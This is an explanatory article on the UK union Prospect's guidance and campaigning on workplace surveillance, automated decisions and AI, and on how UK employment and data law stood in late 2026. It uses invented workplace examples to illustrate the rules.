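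The list of workers' data rights in Prospect's 2021 guide omits one that could help. Under the UK GDPR, a worker can object to the use of her data for reasons particular to her situation. An engineer hiding from a violent former partner, for example, might object to a record of where she parks at night. The employer must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds that override hers or needs the data for a legal claim. She has this right only if the employer's legal basis is legitimate interests or a public task, not her contract, so a rep who asks about the legal basis can find out whether she can object.

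### From consultation to a technology agreement

Prospect summed up its approach in the 2021 guide as "consult, negotiate, challenge and organise". Consultation includes data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), and negotiation aims to turn the employer's answers into commitments. Challenge means campaigning, as the union did in 2020 with a petition against monitoring features in Microsoft's Office 365. Pakes reported that Microsoft had changed the software's privacy settings in response to concerns, but did not say whether the petition had contributed.

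Organising means holding meetings, gathering members' experiences and recruiting their colleagues. Prospect openly described technology as a good issue for increasing membership. Gaining members serves the union's own interest, but it also gives a branch more bargaining power.

The main goal of negotiation is a technology agreement. Prospect recommended a process developed by IFOW and the union Community, in which the two sides identify the technology and its purpose, assess its effects on work, discuss them and agree a plan. Prospect also listed what reps should look for in the agreement. The right-hand column shows how the list's main points would apply to the invented van trackers.

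| What Prospect told reps to look for | What it could mean for the vans |
|---|---|
| Union involvement from planning to review | The company consults the union before choosing a supplier |
| Assessment of effects on equality, safety and quality of work | The company checks whether tracking makes engineers drive too fast |
| Limits on monitoring | The company uses the trackers only for thefts and emergencies |
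| Safeguards against new uses of old data | Managers can't use the records in performance reviews |
| Ways to check and correct data | Engineers can see their records and explain a detour |
| Retraining for people whose jobs change | The company retrains dispatchers if the system takes over their work |

An agreement gives the union more influence than a DPIA, which the employer writes and can revise alone. But an official from the Communication Workers Union told Brand and colleagues that such agreements are not legally binding, so employers can drop them when they no longer suit. A Prospect official called collective agreements the easiest way to resolve problems, but the researchers also quote Prospect on the need to be "realistic" about workplaces without collective bargaining.

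Most workplaces are in that position. Collins and Atkinson report that collective bargaining sets at least some terms for only 26% of British workers. When a union uses the law to force an employer to recognise it, it gains the right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The union could negotiate over software that sets shifts, but would have no right to negotiate over software that ranks performance. It could press for wider talks by threatening to strike, but the employer never has to reach an agreement.

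Prospect also suggested a route that does not depend on union recognition. If 2% of the workforce ask, the employer must set up arrangements for informing and consulting employees. Prospect left out two conditions that Collins and Atkinson mention: the employer must have at least 50 employees, and at least 15 people must make the request. In a firm of 200, 2% is four people, 11 fewer than the minimum. A successful request leads only to consultation, which Collins and Atkinson consider a weak form of influence because the employer still makes the decision.

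### What unions had won

Prospect included several workplace cases in the 2021 guide. In one, Prospect members at BT set up a data rights sub-committee, which obtained what the union called "useful assurances and rules" on monitoring data and on the use of machine learning to redesign work. Important issues remained unresolved. Prospect did not say what the rules were, so they could be anything from a ban on certain uses to a promise to keep the union informed.

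At the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, Prospect negotiated much higher pay for professional staff who accepted new technology, more flexible working and an expectation that they would be contactable. The deal was a gain for staff, but it compensated for the changes instead of limiting them. It is also hard to reconcile with the union's campaign for a right to disconnect. The union announcement that Prospect cites dates from January 2017, before the GDPR took effect, so DPIAs played no part in the deal.

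Prospect's third case from its own workplaces is scheduling software at the Animal and Plant Health Agency. The agency dropped the software because it was less efficient than its staff, so the branch's objection may have had no effect.

Other cases involved unions that Prospect did not name. Northumbrian Water agreed with trade unions to introduce telematics, which records how and where people drive, and an app that gave drivers full access to their data. A driver could use the app to dispute a mistake, but access does not restrict what managers do with the records. At the Environment Agency, unions sought a privacy switch for leased cars, but Prospect did not report whether they got one.

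Prospect chose these cases as examples and did not say how many negotiations had failed. They all predate the guide, so they can't show whether it helps reps negotiate. Computer Weekly reported in February 2022 that Prospect had several groups of workers in negotiations over data and technology, but did not name the employers.

Collins and Atkinson describe a stronger result at the delivery company Hermes, where the GMB union won changes to the software itself. Hermes had to reprogram its payment system so that couriers received at least the minimum wage and got their bonuses automatically. The agreement also gave couriers a way to challenge decisions made by technology.

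### When a manager approves the output

In a poll for Prospect in late 2021, 66% of workers wanted humans to review decisions made by AI. The union's 2021 guide explained the rules on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced those rules, but the new rules still exclude many of the decisions that concern Prospect.

Under the current version, in *Rights of the data subject*, an employer must tell people about any solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It must also let them comment on the decision, contest it and get a human to intervene. These duties don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

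If software recommends warnings for 40 employees and a manager approves them all in ten minutes, she spends an average of 15 seconds on each, and the employees could argue that her involvement was not meaningful. If she instead spends ten minutes reading each file and still approves every warning, the employer can say that she made the decisions. The special safeguards would then not apply, even though the software had picked out the 40 employees and may have influenced her opinion of them.

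Anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person. This helps the employees, but the law sets no threshold for when a manager has relied too heavily on a score. Ministers can make regulations to clarify the test.

Employees may also struggle to find out whether a decision counts as solely automated. An employee may need to know how carefully her manager considered a decision before she can claim the right to information about it. She can request a copy of her personal data, but the file is unlikely to record that.

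A technology agreement could fill the gap, although Prospect's checklist does not quite do so. The checklist has a question about whether the employer will act promptly on requests for human review, which mostly reinforces the existing legal right. A rep could ask for more, such as a rule that managers must explain any score they used in a decision, whether or not they approved the decision personally. Prospect's separate questions about automated tools would help the rep prepare, especially the one about what outcome the system is designed to maximise. For instance, software designed to shorten visits may give low scores to engineers who take on difficult repairs.

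### Newer guidance on AI

Prospect was still offering the 2021 guide to reps in August 2026. Its advice on asking questions remains useful, but its account of automated decisions is out of date, and it predates the widespread use of generative AI.

Much of the newer practical advice for reps comes from the TUC, working with organisations that had helped Prospect with its DPIA guide. IFOW's *GWAIA* (2024), written for the TUC, introduces reps to the Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The assessment covers a system's effects on work in general, so it can address problems such as a loss of autonomy even when the employer handles personal data properly. Workers also help to monitor the system once it is in use. Unlike a DPIA, however, the assessment is one that a union has to persuade an employer to do.

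The TUC (2024) published a toolkit on generative AI, written by AWO, with a checklist for reps. Its subject is closer to how Prospect's members use AI, since the most common use in the union's 2026 survey was generating text.

Prospect's *Tech Workers' Charter* (2023, updated in February 2026) sets out nine rights, which the union drew up with a network of technology workers in Scotland, where many firms are too small for union recognition. At its June 2024 conference, Prospect promised an AI charter for employers to sign. The suggested headings include data privacy, accountability, job security, retraining and "responsible transition" (Prospect, 2024). The last three reflect a growing concern that AI might replace jobs, whereas the earlier guides concentrated on monitoring and automated management.

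A charter can cover workplaces where the union has no bargaining rights, but it depends on employers choosing to sign it and honour it. Recognition gives reps a stronger position. Staff at Nokia in the UK voted to recognise the union in October 2026, according to Prospect's *Union for tech workers*.

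## The laws Prospect asked for and what has happened since

Prospect's guides showed reps how to use the existing law, but that law rarely required employers to negotiate with them over technology, so the union also campaigned for new rights. By December 2026 Parliament had enacted none of the union's main demands in full, but the government was considering a legal duty to consult workers before employers introduce monitoring.

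### From five demands to a whole bill

Prospect made five demands in February 2020. Contracts and collective agreements should include explicit commitments from employers about how they use staff data. Workers should have a right to disconnect. They and their reps should be able to challenge how employers use their data and share in overseeing it, for example by sitting on a company's ethics committee, which the union called "codetermination". Data and equality law should protect groups as well as individuals, and require employers to consult staff about new data tools. Finally, unions should have a voice on public bodies such as the AI Council, which advised the government and had no workers' representative.

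Prospect wanted data law to include rules on the data that employers collect, what they infer from it, how they build profiles of their workforce and whether they sell aggregated data. For the technician in the earlier example, the rules would cover the "low performer" label as well as the task times behind it.

Prospect's demand for a right to disconnect became firmer over time. In 2020 Prospect wanted the right to cover vehicle trackers and wearables as well as out-of-hours messages, but suggested that employers and workers could negotiate the details. In Prospect's *Workers must be consulted on the use of AI* (2021), Pakes called for a legal right to switch off, as in "other advanced economies".

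In January 2021 the union also asked the regulator, the ICO, to update its code on employment practices, as did the Labour Party. In Prospect's *Workers have a right to know when they are being digitally monitored* (2021), Pakes again overstated workers' existing right to be consulted, since the union would not have needed to ask for a duty to consult if workers had always had that right.

That November Prospect urged the government to consider banning employers from using webcams to check on people in their homes, except during meetings and calls. Chi Onwurah, then Labour's shadow digital minister, went further, saying workers should not face digital surveillance "without their informed consent". In its guide the following month, Prospect (2021) argued for duties to consult workers, explain decisions made by AI and provide human oversight. In 2023 it also called for rules on generative AI.

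At its June 2024 conference, Prospect promised to campaign for a "Just Digital Transition", a policy under which new jobs would replace those lost to technology. Prospect's *AI and tech at work* sets out the union's current demands, the first of which is that the government enact the TUC's AI and employment bill in full.

| Demand | Gap it was meant to close | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
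| Commitments on data in contracts and collective agreements (2020) | Employers had to tell staff how they used data but not agree limits with them | Not met |
| Right to disconnect (2020) | Working time rules guaranteed rest but did not expressly stop managers sending messages | Not met |
| Right to challenge data use and share in oversight (2020) | Individuals could contest some automated decisions, but unions had no role in governing data | Partly met for individuals, left open for unions |
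| Duty to consult on new data tools (2020) | Data protection law required consultation only for some high-risk uses | Left open, as one of three government options |
| Data and equality law that protects groups (2020) | Enforcement relied mostly on individual complaints and claims | Not met |
| Union voice on AI bodies (2020) | Key advisory bodies had no workers' representative | Partly met, since Mike Clancy joined an advisory panel in January 2026 |
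| Updated ICO guidance (2021) | The ICO's employment code had not kept up with new technology | Partly met |
| Ban on webcam checks in homes (2021) | Employers could use cameras if they could justify it | Not met |
| Explanation and human oversight of AI decisions (2021) | The special safeguards covered only solely automated decisions | Partly met, but the safeguards still have that limit |
| Rules on generative AI at work (2023) | No employment law dealt with it specifically | Left open |

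### What became law

The ICO published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. Prospect had wanted the regulator to ensure that employers always consult staff, but the guidance did not achieve that. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, still describes consulting workers "where appropriate" as good practice that is generally not mandatory. Labour had also asked for new guidance, so the publication of the ICO's guidance is weak evidence of Prospect's influence.

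Mick Whitley, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in May 2023 to protect workers from harmful uses of AI. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament, he told MPs that he did not intend it to gather dust in the Commons library. Like most bills from backbenchers, it never became law.

The TUC published a fuller bill in 2024. It would have required employers to consult workers before using AI for high-risk decisions, and given workers rights to a personal explanation and a human review. Prospect belonged to the taskforce that produced it, and the CIPD, the professional body for HR staff, was an adviser. The government has not adopted the bill. In June 2026 the Labour MP John McDonnell told a meeting of freelance journalists that they were "not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments" on AI, according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026).

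The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law, but partly in the opposite direction to what Prospect wanted. Previously, an employer could let software alone make a significant decision about someone only if a contract made this necessary, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Act removed that restriction for most personal data and kept a version of it for sensitive data, such as health records. If software cuts the technician's bonus, her employer no longer needs one of those three grounds. The safeguards for solely automated decisions still apply.

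The UK government accepts that these safeguards can still apply when a manager has approved a decision. Software that only makes recommendations can count as making the decision if human oversight is "token or not exercised in good faith". The manager who approved 40 warnings in ten minutes would find it hard to show that their oversight was more than token. The ICO has also published new guidance on what makes human involvement meaningful.

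The Employment Rights Act 2025 offered a better chance of a duty to consult, because Labour had promised one. Labour's *Plan to Make Work Pay* committed the party to making employers consult and negotiate over surveillance technology with unions, or with elected staff representatives where there was no union. But the bill the government published in October 2024 did not include this duty. Big Brother Watch (2024), a privacy campaign group, accused Labour of "backtracking". The industry body techUK, in *What does the Employment Rights Bill mean for the tech sector*, pointed out that ministers had promised a separate consultation on the subject.

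Butler, Pitts and Klein note that the bill was law by December 2025. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Workplace surveillance technologies*, lists monitoring among the things the Act does not cover. The Act also contains no right to disconnect. It helps Prospect indirectly, by giving unions a right of access to workplaces, where they can recruit members and hear their complaints.

The laws that apply to an employer monitoring staff in December 2026 are therefore mainly general ones. It must meet its data protection duties, and it must not discriminate or dismiss people unfairly, whether or not it relied on software. Health and safety law sometimes requires consultation, and public employers must also respect the right to private life.

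### The government's proposals of 2026

In September 2025, Lord Leong repeated the government's promise, telling peers that it had committed to consultation and negotiation over new monitoring technology (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2025). By July 2026, this was only one of three options in the government's consultation paper, which also allowed for doing nothing. The consultation closed on 30 September. The matter was still under consideration on 3 December, according to Hodge's *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (2026).

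The UK government proposes that any new rules cover digital tools that collect or analyse information about workers or make decisions based on it, whether or not the tools use AI. The rules would apply in England, Wales and Scotland. A chatbot that an engineer uses to draft a report would probably fall outside this definition, so none of the options meets Prospect's calls for rules on generative AI or help for people whose jobs disappear.

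One option is a statutory code of practice. A breach alone would not entitle anyone to compensation. But if someone won a related claim, such as unfair dismissal, and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, a tribunal could raise the award by up to 25%. Someone whose employer ranked them unfairly, but did not dismiss or discriminate against them, would usually have no claim, and so no award to raise. People classed as "workers" rather than employees, including many who work through apps, can bring fewer kinds of claim, so they would benefit less.

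Another option is non-statutory guidance, which would be quicker to write and easier to update. But it would create no new remedy, so it would do least for people whose employers already ignore good practice.

A legal duty to consult and negotiate comes closest to what Prospect wants. A lighter version would require the employer to provide information, hear workers' views and record how it had considered them. A stronger version could set minimum time periods and require the employer to negotiate with the aim of reaching agreement. The employer could still go ahead without agreement, as it can after consulting on redundancies, so this falls short of codetermination. However, the government also asked whether employers should need agreement for specified high-risk systems.

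The duty would be more effective if workers could enforce it before the software was in use. The government suggests that tribunals could make employers pay compensation for failing to consult, but a large firm might accept that cost in order to move quickly. The government also asked whether tribunals should be able to suspend a system until the employer had consulted properly. Suspension would be a stronger incentive, because the employer could not use the product it had bought.

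None of the three options would ban webcam checks in homes, and none would require workers' consent, the standard Onwurah set when Labour was in opposition.

The government's evidence that surveillance is growing is weaker than it appears, because it compares the ICO's 2023 poll of adults with the CMI's 2025 poll of managers, which measured different things. The government also cites Prospect's survey of technology workers for its lowest estimate of monitoring, about 20%, so officials knew of the union's research. But the consultation follows from Labour's own commitment and is not evidence that Prospect brought it about.

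In a July 2026 parliamentary debate published by Westminster Brief, one speaker backed the TUC's call to strengthen the Employment Rights Act so that employers must disclose their use of AI and negotiate over its introduction.

### Pakes since his election

Pakes has said little in public about AI and monitoring at work since he entered Parliament in July 2024. In January 2025 he welcomed the government's AI plan and asked about the shortage of AI skills in cities such as Peterborough. Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID* (2025) records that in October he asked ministers to include control over data in their consultation on digital identity. He had been impressed on a visit to Tallinn by how Estonia built civil liberties into its system. This is close to his old concern about who controls data, but he was talking about citizens and the state rather than workers and employers.

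Pakes's contribution to the Employment Rights Bill in December 2025 was about insecure work. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Andrew Pakes contributions to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025) shows him asking how a mere right to request a permanent contract would help a constituent whose employer refused. The same objection applies to a right to be consulted if the employer can go ahead without workers' agreement, though Pakes did not make that comparison.

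Westminster Brief's *Andrew Pakes* lists dozens of his Commons contributions between May 2025 and September 2026, none under a heading about AI or monitoring at work. The subjects include child poverty, youth unemployment and lidos. He may have mentioned workplace technology during a debate on something else, or raised it with ministers in private.

His journalism has changed in a similar way. Before the election, he wrote about digital rights at work (October 2022) and the immediate dangers of AI (June 2023). The later articles listed in LabourList's *Andrew Pakes* are mostly about skills, young people and Palestine, and none has AI or monitoring in its title.

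### Objections to a duty to consult

Consultation takes time and money, and small firms often have no HR staff to organise it. The government also worries that delays could discourage employers from adopting useful technology. Frequent software updates make the problem worse. If a supplier released a major update every three months and each consultation took three months, the employer would never stop consulting. Limiting the duty to significant changes would help, but someone would have to decide what is significant, and a supplier could divide one large change into several small ones.

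Unions reply that consultation can prevent more expensive mistakes. The TUC argues that workers understand their tasks and the risks better than company boards or outside suppliers, and can spot where a product will fail. Prospect's best example is the scheduling program that the Animal and Plant Health Agency abandoned. Asking the field staff first might have saved the agency that expense. But one case doesn't show how often consultation would prevent such failures, or whether the savings would exceed the cost of consulting over systems that work.

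The UK government cites broader evidence from Gallup, which found that business units in the top half for employee engagement were more than twice as likely to succeed as those in the bottom half. This does little to settle the argument, since employees may feel more engaged because their unit is doing well, and a firm can have an engaged workforce without consulting it about software.

Employers also have legitimate reasons to monitor people. Trackers can help find an engineer in danger, and banks may need to record communications to detect fraud. *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces*, by the lawyers Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026), discusses how hard it is to balance security and fraud prevention against workers' rights. A duty to consult need not prevent such monitoring. A bank could discuss its general rules for fraud checks with staff without warning a particular suspect. Prospect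 has negotiated tracking for safety reasons, and its proposed webcam ban was limited to people's homes. A total ban there could still cause problems if an employer had a strong security reason to watch a remote worker, a case Prospect's short announcement did not address.

Another objection is that Britain already has enough law. Gillham and her colleagues ask whether the government's proposals would make employers' obligations clearer or more complicated. The government says existing law provides "a strong foundation" but admits that employers do not always understand or apply it. Guidance may be enough if ignorance is the main problem, but any employers who understand the law and ignore it are unlikely to follow advice. The TUC made this argument about the previous government's AI principles, predicting that they would fail because they lacked legal force and regulators were under-resourced.

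Better enforcement would still leave workers without a general right to negotiate over monitoring, and consultation before a system starts might not help someone it later misjudges. In *Labour's workplace AI rules need a worker challenge right*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes that employers preserve the evidence behind a disputed score, pause serious consequences until a person has reviewed it, and correct any later decisions that relied on the error. In the technician's case, the firm would keep the record of her 65-minute visit, add the explanation about the locked cabinet and revise her annual review. This would help her more than a general statement that the firm uses software in appraisals, but it would be more work for the employer, which would have to trace where each score had gone.

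Prospect has its own interest in the issue, because a duty to consult unions would give workers another reason to join one. It launched its section for technology workers on the same day in November 2021 that it published its figures on rising surveillance, and put the subject "front and centre in the drive to unionise the sector". That interest is a good reason to check the union's figures, but the argument for consultation does not depend on its motives. Under Labour's original commitment, employers in workplaces without a union would consult elected staff representatives, so workers would not have to join Prospect to benefit. Those representatives would need training and time away from their normal work to question a supplier's claims, and a union can provide expert help that they may not have.
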